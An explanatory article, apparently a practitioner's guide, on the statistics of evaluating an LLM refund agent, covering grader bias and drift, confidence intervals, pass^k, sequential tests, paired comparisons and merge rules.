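Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that earlier studies mistook graders' uncertainty for favouritism towards their own answers. A grader that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise any wrong answer to it, including another model's. The researchers replaced the grader's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked how often the grader still chose it. Across four earlier experiments, this baseline accounted for about 90% of the apparent bias, and only about half of the findings remained statistically significant. On one benchmark, Qwen 2.5 7B chose its own inferior answer 37.6% of the time, only 4.9 percentage points more often than it chose another model's.

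Pombal and colleagues also compared each grader's treatment of its own failures with its treatment of other models' failures, so general leniency can't explain their ratios. Some bias probably remains, but its size depends heavily on the model and the task. If the shop's agent and grader have always come from the same family, the measured t already includes this bias. But if the shop moves its agent to the grader's family, t may fall and the new agent may look better than it is.

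### When the grader changes

A new grader can change the pass rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose an upgrade makes the grader stricter, so that s falls from 0.95 to 0.90. An agent with a true rate of 88% now scores 82% instead of 86%, which looks like a regression.

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer grader models, and every change of version shifted the scores. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered them by 133 points out of 1,000, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. Another grader, Sonnet 4, became unavailable halfway through the study. In Yagubyan's experiments, rewording the grader's prompt without changing its meaning also changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

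The shop should therefore treat its grader like any other software dependency. It can pin the model version, keep the rubric and settings under version control, and change the grader and the agent in separate merges. After changing the grader, it regrades the stored expert-labelled transcripts to get the new s and t. It also regrades the baseline's stored transcripts, so that it can compare the old and new agents under the same grader without paying to run the old agent again.

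A small fixed set is enough to detect large shifts. In Sunkavalli's data, having both versions grade the same 20 essays would reveal four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays. A pass or fail contains less information than a score, so the shop would probably need more transcripts.

### Whether model graders belong in CI

AI Evals FAQ's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025) advises teams to favour assertions and other deterministic checks over model graders in CI, mainly to limit cost, since these tests run often. It recommends model graders more for live traffic, where nobody has written down the right answers.

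Model graders' error rate is a further reason for caution. If a grader passes a correct response 95% of the time (s = 0.95) and its errors are independent, a flawless agent would pass all of the Chrome guide's 30 or so model-graded cases only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰).

Anthropic recommends deterministic graders where possible and model graders where necessary, and it expects conversational agents to need both. An agent can issue the correct refund but explain it rudely or wrongly, and no simple assertion covers every way of being rude. Without a model grader, an edit that spoils the agent's tone could pass every check and reach customers. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study similarly wanted code to check formats, counts and specific phrases, and a model to check criteria they couldn't easily turn into code.

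Both sides prefer code where it works, so they disagree mainly about how to grade what code can't check. The error rates suggest that a single rejection by a model grader should not block a merge, but that a clear fall in the pass rate it reports over many trials can. The shop can also rely less on the grader over time. If nearly all the transcripts rejected for unclear explanations turn out to lack the amount or the payment date, code can check for those details instead.

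## How many trials a pass rate needs

Suppose the shop has extended the refund agent to orders where only some items are damaged. It wants at least 85% of these conversations to succeed before customers get the feature, and the agent passes 45 of 50 trials, or 90%. But an agent that really succeeds only 80% of the time would do at least this well in about one in twenty sets of 50 trials. Even if the grader makes no mistakes, the shop needs to know how far the true rate could be from 90%.

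### The range around an observed rate

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of uses. For a pass rate p̂ from N trials, the textbook method gives p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N). The square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in p̂. This method fails on small suites. If all 50 trials pass, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the agent can never fail.

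Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the textbook method on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 trials, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which behaved well at every size they tried. The Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/2N ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

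with z = 1.96 for 95%. It contains every true rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate and not from p̂. If all 50 trials pass, it runs from 93% to 100%.

Bhardwaj gives a verdict of pass if this whole interval is at or above the required rate, fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise.

| Trials | Passed | 95% Wilson interval | Verdict at a required 85% |
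|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

The agent needs 200 trials to pass, and even then one more failure would have made the result inconclusive. An agent whose true rate is exactly 90% has only about a 56% chance of passing 180 or more of 200 trials, so a team that plans for 200 should expect an inconclusive result nearly half the time. With 400 trials, the chance of a clear pass rises to about 86%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many trials, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials.

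### Behaviour that must never occur

Some failures should never happen, such as the shop's agent paying a customer who has failed the identity check. Suppose the shop runs 300 trials with impostors, and the agent refuses every time. An agent that pays one impostor in 100 would still have a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of refusing all 300. At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1%.

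The general version is called the rule of three. After N trials without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate q satisfies (1 − q)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/N. The shop would need about 3,000 trials with no failures to lower that limit to 0.1%. If 2,000 impostors contact the shop each year, a 1% failure rate means 20 wrong payments a year, and a 0.1% rate means two.

A single failure, on the other hand, proves that the agent can do it. No number of passing trials can prove that it never will, which is one more reason to have the refund tool itself block the payment. The 300 trials are also weak evidence about impostors who behave differently from the ones in the test. If all 300 used the same script, the 1% limit applies only to that script.

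### These tasks, or tasks like them

The same problem affects ordinary pass rates. The shop could get its 200 trials by running one task 200 times, 200 tasks once each, or anything in between. The best split depends on whether the shop wants to know how the agent does on these particular tasks or how it would do on other tasks of the same kind.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating the tasks in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. A score then depends on whether the sample happened to contain harder or easier tasks, and on which answers the model happened to give. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these two sources of variation data noise and prediction noise. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a corresponding distinction between benchmark accuracy, which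 is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

Let n be the number of tasks and K the number of trials of each. Let B be the variance between tasks, meaning how much their true pass rates differ, and W the average variance within a task, meaning how much its result changes from trial to trial. The variance of the overall pass rate is then

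- W/(nK) as a measure of these tasks
- B/n + W/(nK) as a measure of tasks like them

The standard error is the square root. With B = 0.06 and W = 0.08, which correspond to a pass rate of about 83%, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Design | Total trials | On these tasks | On tasks like them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 trial each | 100 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 100 tasks, 5 trials each | 500 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
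| 500 tasks, 1 trial each | 500 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Only the total number of trials matters when estimating the pass rate on these 100 tasks alone. If the estimate is meant to cover similar tasks too, repeating the same 100 soon stops helping, because more repeats don't shrink the term B/n. Even unlimited trials on them would leave a standard error of 2.4 points, while running 500 tasks once each gives 1.7. However, writing 400 more good tasks may cost the shop far more than running 400 more trials.

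Miller advises increasing K until W/K is much smaller than B, then stopping. In his example, tasks have true pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so W is twice B. Compared with one trial per task, two trials cut the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds.

To estimate W, the team needs at least two trials of each task. If a task passes c of K trials, the estimate of its within-task variance is c(K − c)/(K(K − 1)), and W is the average of these estimates over all tasks. B is the variance of the observed task pass rates, minus W/K. A team that only wants the standard error for tasks like these can skip estimating W and B, and divide the standard deviation of the task pass rates by √n.

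A common mistake is to pool the trials and treat them as nK independent results. With 100 tasks and five trials each, this gives a standard error of 1.7 points. The correct figure is 2.8 points for estimating the pass rate on similar tasks, or 1.3 for the pass rate on these 100 tasks alone. Pooling can understate the standard error across tasks by a much larger factor. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, including refunds and booking changes, with 20 trials of each task. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate, 66.5%, with a standard error of 1.9 points across tasks. Pooling its 10,140 trials would have given less than 0.5 points.

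Repeated runs of a fixed suite can't reveal data noise. Wang describes a model that always gives the same answers and gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Its score never varies from run to run, but on another 100 questions of the same kind it would typically be about five points higher or lower.

Lowering the temperature to steady the score has a similar problem. Suppose that at temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer on each of Miller's evenly spread tasks. Every task then either always passes or always fails, so W falls to zero, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run estimates performance on similar tasks no more precisely than before, and repeating it no longer helps.

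The choice between the two intervals depends on the decision the shop is making. Wang compares the narrower one to a driving theory test with published questions, where the aim is to learn those questions. A regression suite is partly like this, since the shop wants the agent to keep handling the cases in it. If the shop wants to tell its managers what share of partly damaged orders the agent will handle, it needs the wider interval. Even that interval covers only tasks collected in the same way, so a suite built from past failures still won't represent the shop's customers in general.

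*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST's page introduces, uses a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. This gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy in many cases, but requires more assumptions. It also separates variation between runs of the same question from variation between questions. The language models tested averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, results varied less between runs of the same question but more between questions.

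### When tasks come in families

The formula B/n assumes the tasks were chosen independently. Many suites break this assumption, including the shop's set of five cases made from one ticket by changing one fact at a time. If the agent misunderstands the original ticket, it may fail several of the variants too.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for tasks from the same source rising and falling together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, about three times as much. A formula from survey research predicts the effect in advance. If each source supplies m tasks, the variance grows by a factor of

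1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is 0 if tasks from the same source are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always get the same result. Suppose the shop builds 100 tasks from 20 tickets, five from each, and ρ is 0.5. The variance triples, so the 100 tasks are worth about 33 independent ones, and with one trial each the standard error rises from 3.7 points to 6.5.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of reusing templates on a small mathematics model's scores. When each of 100 problems came from its own template, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide as before, so they contained the right value only 51% of the time.

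Coding tasks from the same software project were much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs, Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

Clustered methods need samples from a reasonable number of sources. When Qiu's samples came from only two projects, intervals made by resampling whole projects contained the right value 53% of the time, and with one project they never contained it. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results. Ten earlier agents' results predicted the spread for a typical new agent to within about 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. The prediction had to account for how the tasks were drawn. On the mathematics problems, the short formula above underestimated the increase in standard deviation by 13% to 21%. The shop can use old runs of its suite in the same way, at no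 extra cost.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two agents with the same pass rate can behave quite differently when the same task comes up again and again. Two measures capture this:

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, averaged over the tasks.
- pass^k is the chance that all k trials succeed, averaged over the tasks.

Code-generation researchers introduced pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits work where a program can be tested and one good attempt is enough. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for customer service, where an agent should be dependable. The benchmark has a language model play shop or airline customers, then compares the final database with the correct one. The best agent of the time, based on GPT-4o, succeeded in over 60% of retail trials,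 but its pass^8 was below 25%.

If a task has had K trials and c of them succeeded, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(K, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first formula is the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. Say the refund agent passes 8 of 10 trials of a task. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten trials, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 47%. Simply cubing the observed rate gives 51%, and that shortcut comes out too high on average. The trials also have to be independent. If one trial leaves a refund in the database that the next one finds, neither measure means what it should.

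Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and therefore passes three in a row 42% of the time (0.75³). The 42% figure holds only if the agent has a 75% chance of success on every task.

| Agent | Pass rate | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 50% on the other half | 75% | 94% | 56% |

For a given average pass rate, the more pass rates vary between tasks, the higher pass^k is and the lower pass@k is. For k = 2, pass^2 equals B, the variance between tasks, plus the square of the average pass rate. A team therefore can't work out pass^k from the average pass rate alone and has to run each task several times.

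In the experiments by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had a pass rate of 66.5% and passed all 20 trials on 47.5% of the tasks, a measure called pass^20. If its chance of passing a trial had been 66.5% on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. The actual figure is much higher because its failures are concentrated in tasks it often or always gets wrong. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, was nine points behind on the pass rate, at 57.4%, but 30 points behind on pass^20, at 17.6%. Passing all 20 trials doesn't mean that an agent will always pass. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% on a task passes all 20 trials 36% of the time.

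Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that face customers. But each of the shop's customers usually has one conversation, so both agents in the table would fail one customer in four. The plain pass rate tells the shop how many customers get a wrong outcome, and pass^k helps it see whether the failures are spread across many cases or concentrated in particular ones. The shop can act on this by sorting tasks into those the agent solves in every run and those it solves inconsistently, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does. Concentrated failures are easier to handle because the agent can hand those cases to a person.

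As a merge rule, pass^k is even stricter than requiring every task to pass once. An agent that succeeds on 98% of trials has a 36% chance of passing each of 50 tasks once, but a 5% chance of passing each of them three times out of three.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Running a fixed number of trials is wasteful when the result is clear early. If an agent fails the first ten, another 90 are unnecessary. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets a team stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

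Suppose the shop is happy with a pass rate of 90% and wants to reject 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of failing a 90% agent and a 10% chance of passing an 80% agent. The test keeps a running number, the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better 80% explains the results than 90% does. It works as follows:

1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. After each success, the shop multiplies it by 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. After each failure, it multiplies it by 0.20/0.10, or 2.
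3. If the ratio reaches 18 (0.90/0.05), the agent fails. If it drops to 0.105 (0.10/0.95), the agent passes. Otherwise the shop runs another trial.

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row to fail. Wald's approximation gives an average of about 54 trials, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. The real averages are slightly higher because the last trial usually carries the ratio a little past the boundary. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 102 trials. Bhardwaj gives averages of 52 and 34 trials for the same case, but the paper's formulas also yield about 54 for both.

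Sequential testing saves more trials for some agents than for others. An agent whose true pass rate is about 85%, between the two values, needs around 80 trials on average, and an unlucky run can take more than 102. An agent that never fails would need 20 trials instead of 102, a reduction close to the 78% in Bhardwaj's own experiments.

### Why looking early causes false alarms

Many teams already stop early, but without boundaries designed for it. They watch the results come in, run an ordinary significance test every so often and stop once it shows a problem. Each repeat of the test raises the chance of a false alarm.

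If the shop runs trials in batches of 20 and blocks the change when 15 or fewer pass, an agent with a true pass rate of 90% has a 4.3% chance of being blocked by one batch. If the shop runs up to five batches and blocks the change at the first bad one, the chance rises to 20%. Testing the accumulated results instead of each batch separately helps somewhat, because successive tests share most of their data. Five evenly spaced tests at the usual 5% level still give a false alarm about 14% of the time. With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is bound to happen eventually.

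Looking early can also hide regressions. If the shop accepts a change when at least 18 of 20 trials pass, an agent with a true pass rate of 80% is accepted 21% of the time. If the shop runs a second batch whenever the first fails, that rises to 37%.

Wald's boundaries account for repeated checks. When the true rate is 90%, the next trial leaves the ratio unchanged on average (0.9 × 0.80/0.90 + 0.1 × 2 = 1). Because the ratio starts at 1 and never goes below zero, its chance of ever reaching 18 is at most 1 in 18, however often the shop checks. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for cheaper evaluations, uses intervals with a similar property, called anytime-valid because they hold whenever the analyst stops.

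*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that ends the trials once the estimate is precise enough, without testing for a pass or a fail. This suits a team that wants to know the pass rate itself. After 20 straight successes, Wald's test passes the agent, but the Wilson interval still runs from 84% to 100%. Narrowing the interval to ten points takes about 140 trials if the agent passes 90% of them. The paper argues that Bayesian conclusions remain valid whatever rule ended the data collection. This is true of the probabilities assigned to different pass rates, but the Bayesian method doesn't keep false alarms at a chosen level such as 5%. A team that wants that guarantee still has to check how often its stopping rule blocks a good agent.

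All these methods depend on the order of the trials. If the suite starts with its 20 easiest tasks, Wald's test can pass the agent before it tries a hard one, so the shop should draw the tasks in random order. *Knowing When to Stop* warns that the decision to stop can also be unreliable if earlier results influence which tasks are picked or if the model changes during the run.

The shop also has to choose the two rates and the error levels before the first trial. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) lists this as one of the method's difficulties, because the choice often takes statistical expertise or knowledge of the field. The paper also notes that the stopping point varies from run to run. Two developers testing the same agent may get the same verdict, one after 20 trials and the other after 90, so the record of a run should include the number of trials and the boundaries as well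 as the result.

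## Comparing a change with the previous version and deciding whether to merge

To decide whether to accept a prompt edit, the shop needs a merge rule as well as the agent's pass rate. The usual rule is that every test must pass. With an agent that succeeds in 98% of trials on 50 tasks, this rule blocks nearly two in three harmless changes. If the shop instead tolerates up to three failures, it blocks an unchanged agent only 2% of the time, but more than half the time it also accepts an agent whose true pass rate has fallen to 93%.

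A better rule is to compare the new version with the old one. How well this works depends on how small a drop in performance the suite can detect.

### How large a fall a suite can detect

Suppose the shop runs n trials of each version and treats all of them as independent. It accepts a 5% chance of blocking a harmless change and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall of size δ. Statisticians call the chance of catching a real fall the test's power. The number of trials per version is

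n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / δ²

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% and 0.842 to the 80%. If the old version passes 90% of trials, the formula gives these numbers:

| True fall in the pass rate | Trials of each version |
|---|---|
| 19 points | 50 |
| 10 points | 155 |
| 5 points | 540 |
| 3 points | 1,400 |
| 1 point | 11,600 |

A team that runs 50 tasks once per version will reliably detect only very large drops in the pass rate. A drop of a given size is easier to detect when the old version rarely fails. Detecting a drop from 98% to 95% takes about 460 trials of each version, a third of the number needed to detect a drop from 90% to 87%.

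Bhardwaj's estimate that detecting a ten-point fall takes about 100 trials holds only for a very reliable agent. At Bhardwaj's assumed power of 90%, the formula gives 108 trials per version for an agent that starts with a 98% pass rate and 215 for one that starts at 90%.

If the shop has already recorded thousands of trials of the old version, it practically knows that version's pass rate, and it needs about 780 trials of the new version instead of 1,400 to detect a three-point fall. The comparison is fair only if the model, tools and grader have not changed since those trials.

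### Comparing task by task

The shop can learn more from the same trials by comparing the versions task by task. Suppose it runs both versions once on 200 refund tasks. The old version passes 170 and the new one passes 160.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 156 | 14 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 26 |

An ordinary test uses only the totals, 170 and 160. It gives a p-value of about 0.19, meaning that two equally good versions would differ by at least this much, in either direction, about 19% of the time. Few teams would block a change on that evidence.

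McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, excludes the 182 tasks on which the versions agree. If the edit made no difference, each of the other 18 tasks would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like 18 tosses of a fair coin. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, would then occur about 3% of the time. If the shop counts only splits in which the new version does worse, because the merge decision depends on that, the p-value is 0.015.

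The ordinary test is less sensitive because it allows for the chance that one version got harder tasks. Here both versions got the same tasks, so a difference in task difficulty can't explain the gap. The standard error of the five-point fall is 3.8 points if the shop ignores the pairing and 2.1 points if it uses it.

How much pairing helps depends on how often results change from pass to fail or back, which researchers call flips. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of δ, the number of tasks is roughly

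N = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (share of tasks that flip) / δ²

With 9% of tasks flipping, as in the example, the shop needs about 220 tasks to detect a five-point fall. Without pairing, it would need about 710 trials of each version. But if every task had the same pass rate, pairing would not reduce the number of trials needed, because the old version's result on a task would not help predict the new version's.

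Repeating trials is also more useful for comparing versions than for estimating a pass rate on similar tasks. In a paired comparison, the difficulty that a task poses for both versions cancels out. With the earlier variances of 0.06 between tasks and 0.08 within them, the standard error of the difference on 100 tasks is 4.0 points with one trial per version and 1.8 with five, provided the edit affects all tasks about equally. If the edit helps some tasks and harms others, that variation remains however many trials the shop runs on each task.

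With several trials per task, the shop has a difference in pass rates for each task instead of a flip. It can then use a permutation test, in which a program decides at random whether to swap the labels "old" and "new" on each task, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that produce a fall at least as large as the one observed.

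Both methods assume that the tasks are independent. If ten of the 14 newly failed tasks are variants of the same two tickets, the 14-to-4 split is much weaker evidence than it looks, and the program should swap the labels for all of a ticket's variants together. Someone should also read the 14 transcripts, which may show what the edit broke, such as the handling of late orders.

### Detecting falls of less than one point

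In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used McNemar's test to check whether speeding up a model makes it worse. Companies commonly speed up models through quantization, which means storing some of a model's numbers with fewer digits. The researchers, all at Amazon, compared altered and unaltered versions of several open-weight models on up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. They tested only for drops in accuracy.

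They first made changes that should not matter, such as running the same command again or using a different GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of results still flipped because of the rounding differences that affect any model server. The test flagged none of these changes.

| Model and change | Results that flipped | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same command again | 1.3% | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
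| Llama 3.1 8B, different GPU | 2.7% | +0.14 points | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit version of the model | 8.7% | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 9.0% | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 4.2% | −0.29 points | 0.025 |

The two 8-bit variants of the smaller model had almost the same number of flipped results, but only one had become worse. About 54% of its flips went from right to wrong. A limit on the number of flips would have treated the two variants alike, and a rule that ignored drops of less than two points would have accepted both.

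The smallest fall, 0.29 points, is the least certain. If the two models were equally good, a p-value that low would still occur one time in 40, and the study tested 13 altered variants. Another variant fell from 57% to 18%. This pointed to a bug in the serving software, since the same model did much better in a different program. Kübler and colleagues suggest also using the test to check changes to serving software.

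The shop can use the same method but probably won't get the same precision. Running 25,282 trials costs about $760 at three cents per trial and $126,000 at $5 per trial. With 200 tasks and the same share of flips, the standard error is about 2.1 points instead of 0.2.

Kübler and colleagues propose saving money by dropping questions that never flip, because they add nothing to the comparison. They ran the original model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Removing those questions nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86% of the flips caused by one kind of quantization and 89% of those caused by another.

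This makes sense for quantization, which slightly changes all of a model's calculations and mostly affects questions the model was already unsure about. But a prompt edit can affect tasks that the agent has always passed. If the shop deletes the 30-day limit, some of those tasks may start to fail, and a suite trimmed in this way would no longer contain them.

### The same results under different merge rules

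The shop can now decide whether to merge a change in several ways. It can require a fixed minimum pass rate, such as 80%. It can block the change only if the fall in pass rate is statistically significant (its p-value is below a chosen level, such as 5%). Or it can require evidence that the new version is at most slightly worse than the old one. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it for drugs that are cheaper or safer than existing ones and only need to work about as well.

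For a non-inferiority test, the shop first chooses a margin, say five points. It then calculates a 90% interval for the fall, which is the observed fall plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, and merges only if the upper end is below the margin. A version that really is five points worse then has a 5% chance of being merged.

The next table applies these rules to three possible results on the 200 tasks. In each, the old version passed 170. "Lost" tasks went from pass to fail, and "gained" tasks went from fail to pass.

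| Result | 90% interval for the fall, in points | At least 80% pass | No significant fall | Less than 5 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 lost, 9 gained | −3.5 to 3.5 | Merge | Merge | Merge |
| 12 lost, 8 gained | −1.7 to 5.7 | Merge | Merge | Block |
| 14 lost, 4 gained | 1.6 to 8.4 | Merge | Block | Block |

The fixed threshold accepts everything because it doesn't compare the new version with the old one. An agent could fall from 95% to 80% over several merges without breaking the rule. Raising the threshold to 85% doesn't solve this, because an unchanged agent with a true rate of exactly 85% would then fail nearly half the time. A threshold is better suited to deciding whether a new feature is good enough to launch.

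If a team blocks a merge only when there is a statistically significant fall in the pass rate, a worse version can be merged because the team ran too few trials to detect the fall. Running fewer trials therefore makes merging easier. With 50 independent trials of each version, a fall from 90% to 80% goes undetected about 60% of the time.

Under a non-inferiority rule, the developer who wants to merge must show that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, so careless testing makes merging harder. If each version gets only 50 trials and both have a true pass rate of 90%, the developer can reliably show only that the new version is less than about 15 points worse. A team that required a three-point margin with so few trials would block nearly every change.

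The middle row is easier to handle with three possible verdicts. The change passes if the shop has shown that it is less than five points worse, fails if the drop is statistically significant, and is otherwise inconclusive. If a change loses 12 tasks and gains 8, the shop then runs more trials, and the developer doesn't have to defend an edit that may be harmless.

A small but real drop in accuracy can meet the conditions for both a pass and a fail. For the smaller Llama model with 8-bit attention and cache, the interval for the drop runs from about 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the model is clearly worse than before, but by clearly less than two points. Kübler and colleagues note that a faster model can be worth some loss of accuracy, so a team should decide before the test whether it will accept that trade.

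Small accepted losses also add up. If each of ten merges lowers the agent's score by one point, the agent ends up ten points worse, even though each version was nearly as good as the one before it. The shop can guard against this by also comparing each candidate with a fixed reference, such as the version it released three months ago.

### Bhardwaj's verdict and its evidence

Bhardwaj's rule for comparing versions also has three verdicts, but with different definitions. The team chooses δ, the smallest drop that matters, and runs trials of both versions.

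- The change fails if the p-value is below 5% and the observed fall is at least δ.
- It passes if the p-value is 5% or more and there were enough trials to detect a fall of δ with the chosen power.
- Anything else is inconclusive.

Requiring enough trials improves on rules that merge whenever a fall is not significant, but a pass does not prove that nothing got worse. Suppose the shop chooses a δ of ten points and a power of 90%, and runs 215 trials of each version. The old version passes 194 and the new one 183, a fall of five points. The p-value is just over 5%, so the change passes, although the 90% interval for the fall extends to slightly more than ten points. If the new version really were five points worse, it would pass about half the time.

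The condition for failing is a bigger problem. When the true fall is exactly ten points, the observed fall is below ten about half the time, and the rule then can't fail the change. In this example, about 50% of runs would fail the change, 40% would be inconclusive and 10% would pass it. Bhardwaj states a theorem that the rule fails such a change at least 90% of the time, but the proof outline covers only the p-value and omits the condition on the observed fall. For 90% of runs to fail the change, the true fall would have to be about 15 points.

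More trials do not always help. If the new version is truly five points worse, a very large number of trials will make the p-value tiny and the observed fall very close to five points. The change will still neither pass nor fail, however many more trials the team runs.

Bhardwaj also describes a Bayesian verdict that avoids this problem. It depends on the probability that the true pass rate fell by more than δ, given the results and an assumption about which pass rates were plausible beforehand. The change fails if that probability is above 95% and passes if it is below 10%. If all pass rates were equally plausible beforehand, the 194 and 183 passes give a probability of about 6% that the rate fell by more than ten points, so the change passes. More trials of a version that is five points worse would push this probability towards zero.

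The whole suite passes only if every scenario passes. If each of 50 scenarios independently has a 95% chance of passing when a change is harmless, the suite passes only about 8% of the time.

Bhardwaj tested the framework, AgentAssay, on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three scenarios: online shopping, customer support and writing code. The experiment had 7,605 trials, an average of 507 for each combination of model and scenario. Three scenarios are too few to tell how well the methods would work on other agents, but the experiment cost $227 in total, so other teams could afford to repeat it.

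Bhardwaj's "behavioural fingerprints" summarise the transcript of each trial as a list of numbers describing such things as which tools the agent used and how its output was structured. A statistical test then checks jointly whether the averages of these numbers have shifted between versions. This method detected 86% of changes, compared with none when using only pass or fail results.

A detection rate of zero suggests that the pass or fail test had too few trials, or that the changes altered how the agents worked without making them fail more often. In the second case, the test's result was correct. If the shop asks its agent to be friendlier, the replies will get longer and the fingerprint will shift, but customers may still get the right refunds. A shifted fingerprint is therefore a poor reason to block a merge, though it does justify reading some transcripts.

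Bhardwaj also reports "100% cost savings" from analysing recorded transcripts, because some checks can reuse existing runs instead of requiring new trials. This works for measuring coverage, or for checking old conversations against a newly written rule, such as a limit on total refunds per order. Recorded transcripts cannot test a new prompt, so the 78% saving from sequential testing is more relevant to a merge decision.

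### Many measures at once

The shop may track correct refunds, clear explanations, tone, the number of turns and the cost per conversation, and it may split each of these by type of order. If it makes 20 independent checks and blocks the merge when any of them shows a statistically significant fall at the 5% level, a harmless change has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). Measures taken from the same trials tend to rise and fall together, which lowers that chance, but it is still higher than with a single check.

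Holm's correction, which Bhardwaj applies across scenarios, keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or below. With 20 checks, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/20, or 0.0025. If it is higher, stop and report no regressions.
3. Otherwise report that regression and compare the next p-value with 0.05/19, the one after that with 0.05/18, and so on. Stop at the first p-value above its limit.

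Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.015. The shop would report all three as regressions without the correction, but only the first with it, because 0.004 is above 0.05/19, or about 0.0026.

This protection makes real regressions easier to miss, and each measure a team adds to its merge rule makes a fall in any one of them harder to detect. If a single check has enough trials to detect a given fall 80% of the time at the 5% level, it detects the same fall only about 37% of the time at the 0.25% level. Restoring the 80% takes slightly more than twice as many trials.

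Kübler and colleagues describe three ways to test six benchmarks together. Their pooled test treats all the questions as one large set. Their "max drop" test takes the benchmark with the most striking fall and simulates how often chance alone would produce one that striking. Fisher's method combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks. In their simulations, pooling worked best when a change did a little damage to every benchmark, the max drop test worked best when it damaged only one, and Fisher's method was a compromise between the two.

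The three p-values can disagree. For one version of the smaller Llama model with 8-bit weights, the pooled p-value was 0.21, but the other two were about 0.013. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three is below 0.05, which raises the chance of a false alarm to at most 15%.

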